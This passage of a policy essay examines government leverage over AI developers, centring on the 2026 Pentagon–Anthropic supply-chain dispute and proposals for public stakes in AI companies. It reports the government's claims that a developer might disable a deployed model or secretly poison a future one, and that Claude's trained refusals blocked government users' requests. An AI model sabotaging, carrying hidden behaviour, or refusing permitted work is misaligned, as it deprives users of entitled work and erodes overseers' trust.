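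The Court also allowed the FCC to rely on a private company to calculate the charges, because the FCC kept the final say. Congress could likewise use private verifiers for AI if an official remained responsible for the final decision.

Commissioners' independence is much less secure, and Congress cannot safely rely on a clause restricting dismissal to keep an AI commission independent. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without claiming any such cause. That September the Court let him keep her out of office and took up *Trump v. Slaughter* to reconsider the 1935 rule. It had already allowed him to remove members of two labour boards while their cases continued.

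Each of the three bills puts its regulator in the Commerce Department rather than an independent commission, under a secretary whom the President can dismiss at any time. Voters can then tell who is responsible, which Croly would have approved of. But a power to approve models would give a President the same leverage over AI developers that the FCC has over broadcasters. A developer losing sales every day while it waits for permission to release a model might agree to change how the model answers political questions.

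Congress could reduce this leverage by limiting the regulator to specified safety risks, requiring it to explain its decisions in writing, and letting developers appeal quickly to a court. It could also let a developer release a model if officials had not objected within, say, 60 days. That would stop a President from extracting concessions by delaying approval, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if testers ran out of time.

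## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a national-interest standard applied to an AI developer (2026)

The government can pressure an AI developer without a licensing law if it is also a customer. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Department excluded the company from its supply chain as a national security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled in August that officials had broken the law and punished the company for speaking out, but the other ruled in September that the exclusion was lawful.

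### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Government users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial product. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

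In its September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that autonomous warfare could mean Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack existed, and launching the strike itself.

The two limits existed only in writing, and Anthropic relied on the Department to honor them. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

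In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under such terms a supplier cannot forbid anything the law allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to drop most of the company's restrictions but kept the two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

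Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He never used the Act, so no court has decided whether a law for putting military orders first can also be used to change the terms of a software licence.

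Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed a formal finding on March 3. Later that week the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

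### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two similarly worded procurement laws. Both let him exclude a supplier only after he finds in writing that excluding it is necessary to protect national security by reducing "supply chain risk", and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
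| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Must come first, unless the matter is urgent |
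| Who heard Anthropic's case | Judge Lin | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2 to 1, September 25 |

The older law also protects fewer systems. According to Just Security, it covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not routine administrative software. Neither side claimed that the law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, and the government's lawyers conceded to Lin that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban.

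Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the finding under the older law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Department obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran). The trade publication Law360 reported that the Department reaffirmed its decision on June 3 and that Anthropic challenged the reaffirmation too (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

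Because the 2018 Act uses broader words, both courts could in principle be right about their own statutes. It is harder to reconcile their conclusions about what the evidence showed and what the Constitution required.

### Can an open refusal count as sabotage?

The government's case before Lin rested on a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its "redlines".

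Anthropic answered with evidence that it had no means of doing so, which the government did not dispute. Each new Claude model replaces the old one entirely, and the Department and its cloud suppliers test it before they use it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivery.

The revised argument fits poorly with what the Department had asked for, because a company planning secret sabotage could sign an "any lawful use" clause and carry out the sabotage anyway. The government's lawyers told Lin that the danger existed regardless of the Department's contractual rights, and she took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the penalties. She held that the older law was about covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms.

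Lin also found procedural failures. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered a milder step, such as buying from another supplier. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had supplied it instead.

She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened, in the same meeting, both to exclude Anthropic as a danger and to compel its help as essential. On March 4, the day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". The threats are weaker evidence than the email, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an unexpected refusal matters more when an army depends heavily on the product. But it is difficult to see why an official would be close to agreeing on a new contract with a company he believed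 might sabotage weapons.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, put more weight on Claude's training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk, because it could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed.

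This is the government's best argument. Anthropic doesn't need a back door into a military network if the refusals are already built into the model it delivers. But the incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation. Amodei then told the Department that the company had no objection, and nobody identified any attempt to stop the operation.

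Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the 2018 Act authorised the exclusion. At the May hearing, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The disagreement is largely about what "manipulate" means. Training a model to refuse a task plainly shapes how it functions, and in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a wider power. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read the last item of a list as similar to the others. On that reading, a limit that a supplier announces and writes into a contract is not manipulation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare,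 criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

The broader reading also covers too much. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the Department could call almost any of them a risk and choose which to exclude. The government admitted to Lin that Claude was no more dangerous to national security than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It said Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it.

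### Notice and free speech

The 2018 Act normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the Department excludes it, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security needs. Katsas held that this satisfied constitutional due process because the Department promptly told Anthropic what it had done and why, and then let the company object. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

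Lin, ruling on the older law, held that the government should have given notice first because it had shown no emergency. Her view seems the better one on these facts. Hegseth had threatened the designation a week before he signed it, and then allowed up to six months to replace Claude. Removing software from military systems takes time even when a danger is real, but asking Anthropic for a written reply would have taken only days. Lin also cited an August decision by the D.C. Circuit itself. It held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company, but left the label in place.

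The courts disagreed most sharply about free speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did it real harm, and that the speech was the reason. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had shown the first two but argued from the timeline that it had not shown the third, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Department had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Department acted only when Amodei rejected the clause. Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual."

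Lin read the same events differently. The two limits had been in the contract for two years, and nobody called them a security risk until the quarrel became public. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", but Katsas dismissed these remarks as rhetoric that rarely decides whether an official act is lawful.

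Michael's memorandum is harder to dismiss than a social media post. In it, he said that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If officials count press statements as evidence of danger, even alongside other evidence, a supplier has reason to keep quiet. Nobody can observe how the Department would have treated a developer that privately refused the clause. According to Axios, the other model-makers agreed to it.

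Henderson did not reach the free speech question, because her reading of the statute was enough to decide the case in Anthropic's favour.

### Who speaks for the nation when it is the customer

Supporters of the Department can fairly say that an elected government stopped a private company from setting military policy. Voters can remove a President who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over Anthropic's founders or the trust that helps choose its board. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If a commander had to wait for that call during an attack, a company executive would share in a decision that the law gives to officers and elected leaders. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its two limits, but even an offer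 to relax them case by case would have given it a part in such decisions.

Amodei said that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and maintained that he was only declining to sell Claude for two purposes. Declining to sell is different from making military decisions as long as the customer has other suppliers, and Hegseth had told him that there were many. If Claude had been the only model able to do some vital military job, like Hale's only wharf in the port, there would have been a serious case for imposing a duty to serve on Anthropic, with payment. That case would not have supported the Department's decision to exclude the company.

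It also matters that Congress never voted on "any lawful use", which Hegseth adopted in a memorandum. Where Congress has not said what AI may do, the officials who want to use the model will often decide what is lawful. Anthropic's limits were a fragile check on that discretion because they depended on the views of a few managers and on the company's willingness to lose business. A statute permitting or banning autonomous killing and mass surveillance by AI would settle the matter with more authority than the company or the Secretary has.

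Many people with relevant experience thought the limits, or at least Anthropic's right to insist on them, deserved protection. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one supporting the Department, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. These briefs reflect professional opinion rather than what voters wanted, and many were mainly about the government's methods.

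Those methods are the best reason to see the case as punishment. Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as her ruling left the Department free to do, but cannot normally forbid everyone else to trade with that supplier. Hegseth's announcement barred every company that sold to the military from doing business with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have forced Amazon, which supplies computing power to Anthropic and cloud services to the Pentagon, to give up one customer or the other.

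A hypothetical developer shows how much this adds to the government's leverage. It earns $100m a year from the Department and $4bn from companies that also do military work. If it refuses a contract term and loses only the contract, the refusal costs it $100m a year. If a boycott also drives away half the other business, the cost is

$100m + 50% × $4bn = $2.1bn

A developer that valued the disputed limit at $500m a year, because of its effect on reputation and staff, would accept losing the contract but give in to the boycott. The government could then set terms for the company's whole business by buying a small part of its output. The FCC has similar leverage when a broadcaster needs a merger approved, but a developer can lose far more than the sale it was negotiating.

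The government did not rule out using this leverage against critics. When Lin asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, he declined to say yes or no.

Lin did reject one of Anthropic's claims, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic relied on the steel seizure case, but Lin found that the company's brief mentions of procurement laws did not show that he lacked the authority to tell federal agencies to stop using a product. She ruled against the agencies that carried out his order, because the order was retaliation and gave Anthropic no hearing.

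### What it cost Anthropic, and what rivals accepted

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

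Anthropic evidently withstood the losses that followed. By the third quarter the whole $200m agreement was worth about one day's sales, and the dispute did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November. But Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest penalties within a month, so these figures are weak evidence of what a boycott would have done. Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. The White House discussed its Mythos model with Amodei in April, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

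The new standard had more effect on Anthropic's competitors, which accepted "all lawful use" and so gave up some control over what the military did with their models. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Department described was "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he is not a neutral judge.

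Competition among AI developers made it easier for the Pentagon to get the looser restrictions it wanted. A developer that insists on a limit can expect to lose the contract to one that does not, so the limit protects the public only if every capable developer adopts it. Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on such a limit, so the decision again falls to Congress.

The Department checked only developers' power to restrict how the military used their products. Its demands did not address the prices small businesses pay for AI, the safety of the more powerful models Anthropic was developing, or the young workers who might lose their first jobs to Claude. Excluding Anthropic probably reduced competition for military contracts. Anthropic said its limits were based partly on testing, so a rule against such limits could discourage developers from acting on their own test results.

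Other contractors now have to guess what might make them a risk. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warned of this in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company can easily tell whether it has signed an "any lawful use" clause, but it is much harder to know whether training a model to refuse a task, or questioning how a customer uses it, might later count as manipulation.

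On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Lawfare published Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects those contractors' right to use Claude in work for anyone else.

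## Proposals for public ownership and profit-sharing (2025 to 2026)

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had its leverage as a customer and two procurement laws. A large shareholder has more direct power because it can help choose a company's directors. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI all suggested making the American public a part-owner of AI companies, while Anthropic leaned towards taxing them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has argued for nationalising developers that fail in the market and for a public AI option, in which a public body builds and runs models.

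| Plan | Money | Votes | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of all dividends | Half | Stays private |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% of each leading developer | Not settled | Stays private |
| Trump's remarks | A stake of unstated size | Not settled | Stays private |
| Anthropic's preference | Taxes on AI companies or on capital gains | None | Stays private |
| Schneier's proposals | Whatever the public developer earns | All | Public |

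### Half the stock

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. The bill would finance one by taxing every company that takes in more than $200m a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. Companies would pay the tax in new stock. A company with 100m shares would issue another 100m to the fund, which would then own half the company. The same rule applies to each class of stock, so at Anthropic the fund would apparently also get as many new special shares as those that give the founders and the trust their power.

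A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's stock and name as many directors as it could. Half the votes are enough to block anything that needs a majority, and at a listed company they would usually be enough to win, because some shareholders never vote. If the owners of a tenth of the private shares did not vote, the fund would cast 50 of every 95 votes.

The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, even though they could conflict. For example, a model that replaces office staff could improve a developer's solvency but harm workers. Nobody could sue the Commission's directors for pursuing these goals, even if doing so hurt the other owners. Berle had warned against giving managers this kind of freedom, but the Commission would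 have to publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could at least see which interests it had favored.

Commissioners could not own AI stock or take a job with an AI company for five years after leaving. The President could remove them only for cause, but that protection has been doubtful since Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission. A President who could replace the commissioners at will would in practice direct half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

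The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else. Google, for example, could no longer use its advertising profits to fund its models. However, since the bill counts chips, data centres and models as AI, one company could still own all three, and a cloud company could still favour its own models over those of its customers.

Whenever a company issued more stock to investors or staff, the tax would require it to give the fund an equal number of shares. Suppose a company worth $800bn has 800m shares, half of them in the fund, and wants to raise $80bn. It would have to issue about 89m shares to the new investors and another 89m to the fund, and the share price would fall from $1,000 to $900. Existing private owners' stake would drop from $400bn to $360bn, so each dollar raised would cost them 50 cents. Developers that depend on outside investment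 would borrow more or build less. Sanders might accept that, since he wants the industry to slow down.

The bill has made no visible progress. Sanders had no cosponsors in June. In mid-August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action beyond referral to the Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The three leading AI proposals before Congress in December focus on safety, and ownership is not among their main provisions.

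### What the fund would pay

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises a direct payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is simple:

5% × $7,000bn = $350bn

$350bn ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,029 each

Under the bill, payments may not require the fund to sell any stock, so the $350bn would have to come from company dividends. Private owners would hold as many shares as the fund and collect the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700bn a year in total. In recent years, large American companies have paid dividends of a little over 1% of their market value, and the leading AI developers have been spending more than they earn.

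| Value of the fund | Dividends as a share of value | Fund's income | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7tn | 5% | $350bn | $1,029 |
| $3.5tn | 5% | $175bn | $515 |
| $7tn | 1% | $70bn | $206 |
| Any | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Even these figures assume that Congress spends all the income on cheques, but the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses.

Sanders conceded the point about profits when reporters raised it, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He argued that the public could not lose, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (quoted in Munis (2026), *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). The public would indeed pay no purchase price, but if Congress came to rely on the fund to pay for clinics and schools, a fall in AI profits would cause a budget shortfall.

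A commission with half the votes could press for bigger dividends, which would leave less money for chips, staff or safety research. A payment of $1,029 a year would help a family but do little to make up for a lost career. For the junior analyst whose work cost an employer $5,000 a month, it would cover about six days of that amount.

### Smaller stakes, and taxes

Trump told reporters in June that he would meet AI companies about giving "pieces" of them to the public. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that industry supporters of the idea had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. His administration did not say how it would vote any stock. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Trump had signed an order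 in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but none had been created by June 2026, according to The Center Square.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first offered the government a stake in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. By July 2026 he was proposing that every leading American developer give a 5% stake to a fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware valued OpenAI's share at about $42.6bn and reported that the talks were still conceptual and that a deal might need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

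OpenAI's $42.6bn comes to $125 of stock per American, and a 5% annual payout on that would give each person about $6 a year. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5% of its stock instead of 50%, each person would receive about $103 a year. Altman told Sanders that he could not support 50%. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sanders dismissed a voluntary 5% as an attempt to buy off the public.

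Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government could pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He also mentioned investment accounts for everyone, and Sanders's summary of the bill notes that Anthropic had elsewhere suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. A profits tax brings in cash as soon as a company makes a profit, but collects nothing while it is losing money, as Anthropic was in the third quarter. Shares can gain value for years before they provide any cash.

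Neither a tax nor a silent shareholding would change how a developer behaves. Suppose a developer can make $12bn by releasing a model now, or $10bn by testing it for three more months first.

| Public's share of profit | Private owners get if it releases now | Private owners get if it tests first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12bn | $10bn |
| 5% | $11.4bn | $9.5bn |
| 50% | $6bn | $5bn |

Profit-sharing gives the public part of the gains from a company's decisions but no say in them, and Croly's graduated profits tax had the same limitation. Owners who care only about money will always choose an early release. They will decide on the same basis what to charge, whether to cut off a small business without explanation, and whether to sell software that replaces junior staff.

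A stake may even make the government a worse regulator. In this example, the Treasury would gain $1bn from the early release if it received half the profit. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) warned that a stake would give the government an interest in whether to limit an OpenAI release. The idea became public days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it promoted the industry it licensed.

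Public shares in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. The usual reply is that the government already profits from every company it regulates through the 21% federal corporate tax, but that tax brings in about the same amount whichever developer wins a customer. Altman's plan to include all the leading developers addresses favouritism among them, but officials would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and free open-weight models, which could reduce the value of the public's shares.

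### What Washington has done with its other shares

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 companies. Two of these stakes show how much the terms matter.

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of its stock for $8.9bn. The government would get 433m shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was nearly $25. Most of the money was grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government got no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on nearly everything. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

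The deal was a good investment, since Intel's stock was far above the government's purchase price of $20.47 a share by the end of the year. But it gave the public almost no power over Intel's conduct, except by making it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories. The pressure that produced the deal came from the presidency and from unpaid grants, and a President has both even if the government owns no shares. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three-quarters of its revenue.

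The government's arrangement with U.S. Steel is nearly the reverse. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a golden share, a small shareholding that carries a veto over specified company decisions. The share pays nothing, but U.S. Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, cut the investment Nippon promised, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name while he is President, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards.

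The veto changed a company decision within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers there. Lutnick told the company's chief executive that the administration would use the golden share to prevent this, and U.S. Steel dropped the plan. The share gives the government no claim on profits, but it lets the government block such decisions, which its $8.9bn of Intel stock does not.

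It is harder to say whether the public gained. The workers kept both their work and their wages, but customers may pay for a plant the company thought it did not need. No official had to hold a hearing or publish reasons. The intervention fits Croly's prediction that officials would protect towns from changes that hurt them.

A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over moving abroad, selling the company or releasing a model that had failed a safety test. These events are fairly clear, and an official could use the veto without running the business. But if the veto also covered the model's political answers or its limits on military use, the holder would have the power that Carr sought over ABC and Hegseth over Anthropic. That power would also be harder to challenge, because a shareholder who objects in private leaves no order for a court to review.

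### Alaska and Norway

Sanders's bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income, and the fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. It held more than $89bn in 2026. According to the bill, the annual payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Some of this variation is political. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget gap, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

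Alaska's fund owns assets all over the world, and its managers sell investments when they need cash, while Sanders's fund would hold stock in one industry in one country. A fund more like Alaska's would gradually sell its AI stock and buy other assets. This would make the cheques safer, but the fund would give up the shareholder votes Sanders wants.

Norway has gone further in separating public revenue from control over companies. It gets its oil income mainly by taxing oil companies' profits at 78% and by owning part of the fields, and it saves the surplus in a fund worth about $2tn. The central bank manages the fund and invests it only outside Norway, so ministers cannot use it to win votes by rescuing a local factory. The fund may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, and it publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting. Norway regulates its oil industry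 through ordinary laws and agencies separate from the fund.

Supporters of public stakes answer fears of political meddling by proposing arm's-length funds based on this model. A fund could also hold non-voting shares. Either approach would work reasonably well for sharing the money, but the fund could no longer do much to stop a dangerous release, which was one of Sanders's main reasons for wanting the shares.

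Owning shares in a company can create a conflict of interest even for a government that has no power to regulate it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had long sold its shares in companies that broke its ethical rules, for instance by contributing to serious human rights abuses. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended such exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which had become some of its largest holdings. Norway had become reluctant to apply its own ethical rules to these three companies.

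### China's one per cent

China is the fullest recent case of a state subordinating large technology firms. Part of its method resembles a golden share. State-backed funds buy about 1% of an important subsidiary, a stake officials call a special management share, and receive a board seat and a say over matters such as content. In April 2021, one such fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Another took 1% of a media subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba around the start of 2023.

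But the state had disciplined these companies mainly by other means. In November 2020 regulators halted the $37bn share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before its stock was due to start trading. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech less than two weeks earlier. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2bn yuan ($2.8bn) for forcing merchants to choose between it and its competitors. That July the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Alibaba and the games company Tencent each promised 100bn yuan for social causes soon afterwards.

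Some of this helped individuals get ahead. Merchants who had been able to sell only through Alibaba could now also use its rivals, much as Wilson had wanted for American shopkeepers. Alibaba's fine was 4% of its annual sales in China, about what the European AI Act would allow. Tutors fared much worse than merchants. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people, and the ban put many smaller companies out of business.

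Alibaba publicly accepted its fine. Suing the government, as ABC and Anthropic did, was not a realistic option. Officials eased the campaign once the economy weakened, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. The companies had learned to follow the leadership's current wishes rather than a set rule.

Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had this danger in mind when he wrote that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". China's record supports his fear of officials who can reward and punish at will. It is weaker evidence against public shareholding itself, because the harshest measures did not require owning shares, and Norway's government owns far more stock without controlling what anyone says. Whether a company can refuse an official and win in court matters more. In the United States it still can, but a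 government that licensed the leading developers, bought their models and voted half their stock would have three ways to punish a company that refused.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, raises a related objection to Sanders's bill, which is that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 restricts this because shared directors can easily lead companies to form a cartel. The bill forbids the Commission to coordinate competitors, but violations would be hard to detect because directors who separately pursued the same five goals would often vote the same way.

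### Would the government have to pay?

Sacks called Sanders's bill "straight up confiscation of property". The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the bill offers shareholders none. Paying them the $7tn the stock is supposedly worth would cost about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

Sanders's answer is to call it a tax, and courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking. Shareholders would also keep every share they own, because the fund would receive new ones. But the new shares would halve the value of the old ones and carry votes, and no ordinary tax does that. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a programme was a taking because it made raisin growers surrender part of their crop, 47% of it in one year, to keep prices up. The Court reached this result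 even though the government could have limited raisin sales without paying anyone. A judge who thought the stock resembled the raisins would probably strike down the bill or order payment. The bill might also fail as a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

A smaller cash tax would avoid most of these problems, as would a gift of 5% if it were really voluntary. But a developer waiting for permission to release a model could feel that it had little choice, as Intel may have when its chief executive's job and its grants were at risk.

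Sanders also defends the bill on moral grounds, arguing that AI companies built their models from everyone's writing, art and code. This is a good argument for sharing some of the profits, but it doesn't justify setting the share at half or requiring chipmakers to pay it. The bill would also pay the same amount to a novelist whose books trained the models and to someone who never wrote anything.

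### Taking over a failed developer, or building a public one

Some people want the state to go further and nationalise AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to be left to oligarchs. Schneier argues for nationalising developers that fail, which has the practical advantage that a bankrupt company is cheap. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took about 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that officials had no legal right to demand the stock, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the case on other grounds.

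The public would get the model, the data and any staff who stayed, along with chips that were losing value and a business that had not covered its costs. The plan's main weakness is its timing, because the public would have no control over developers that succeed, and those are likely to have the most powerful models.

A government could offer a public AI option without waiting for a bankruptcy. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods anyone can inspect. It could not match the best commercial models, and keeping up with them would be very expensive. A government could spend much less by running good open-weight models on public computers and selling access at cost.

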